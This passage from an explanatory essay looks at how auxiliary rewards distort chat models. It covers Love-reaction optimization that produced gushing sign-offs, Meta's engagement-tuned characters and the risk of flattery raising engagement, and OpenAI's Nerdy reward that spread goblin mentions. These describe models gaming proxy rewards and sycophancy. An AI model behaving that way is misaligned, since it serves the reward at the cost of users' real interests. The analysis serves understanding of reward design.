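The helpfulness score fell as the weight on Love reactions grew, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28 percent gain came while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but in their results the version with that gain lost the most helpfulness. They explain that optimizing for Love reactions leaves less room to improve the other scores. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7 throughout, but its share of the total weight fell from 70 to 54 percent. Adding a signal can therefore weaken the primary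 one even if the primary one's weight stays the same, which may be part of what happened at OpenAI.

The model's tone also became more "positive and bubbly". When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for Love reactions, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so the model had probably learned to imitate those endings.

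Before this training, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual Love reactions across ten earlier models, none of which had been trained directly for those reactions. The predictor remained useful in the live trial, where higher predicted scores did bring more Love reactions. The weakness was in using Love reactions as the target, because Han and colleagues say they mainly reflect a positive tone, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't change that.

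The experiment shows a trade-off but doesn't locate a turning point. It compares only three weights, and the helpfulness and safety results come from reward models instead of people's judgments of overall quality.

### Later disclosures

Meta came closer to measuring a limit with its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The composite reward combines a main score, learned from annotators' preferences, with auxiliary scores that predict user behavior, such as whether someone will continue the conversation. Seven of eight newly deployed versions increased engagement in seven-day tests on real users.

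Version 12 reached a win rate of 70.7 percent according to the reward models, but engagement fell. The team then aimed to keep the win rate of later versions below 65 percent. This ceiling is based on a measured decline, but a single failed version can't show exactly where the decline starts. The ceiling also protects engagement, which isn't the same as quality, since people may talk longer to a character that flatters them.

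Nie and colleagues tried five user signals, including Love reactions, and kept only the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions. They used these predictions to select training examples, and say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open question. They also filtered the preference data by differences in length and emoji count so that the main reward model wouldn't learn to favor those features.

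OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its GPT-5 models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for one optional personality, "Nerdy". After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

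OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The evidence that one component caused the distortion is much stronger here than in the sycophancy case, because OpenAI examined the Nerdy reward separately.

A single goblin could be charming, as OpenAI says, but goblins became a problem past some frequency. The reward score depended on much besides creature words, so capping the average score could have suppressed the playful style OpenAI wanted and still left the goblins in place. Removing the reward's preference for creature words would address the problem more directly.

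The habit also spread beyond the answers that earned the reward. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had instructions to use that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Similarly, when training rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for brevity only in correct answers, its wrong answers became shorter too. OpenAI then used some of its model's outputs as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit.

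OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress the words.
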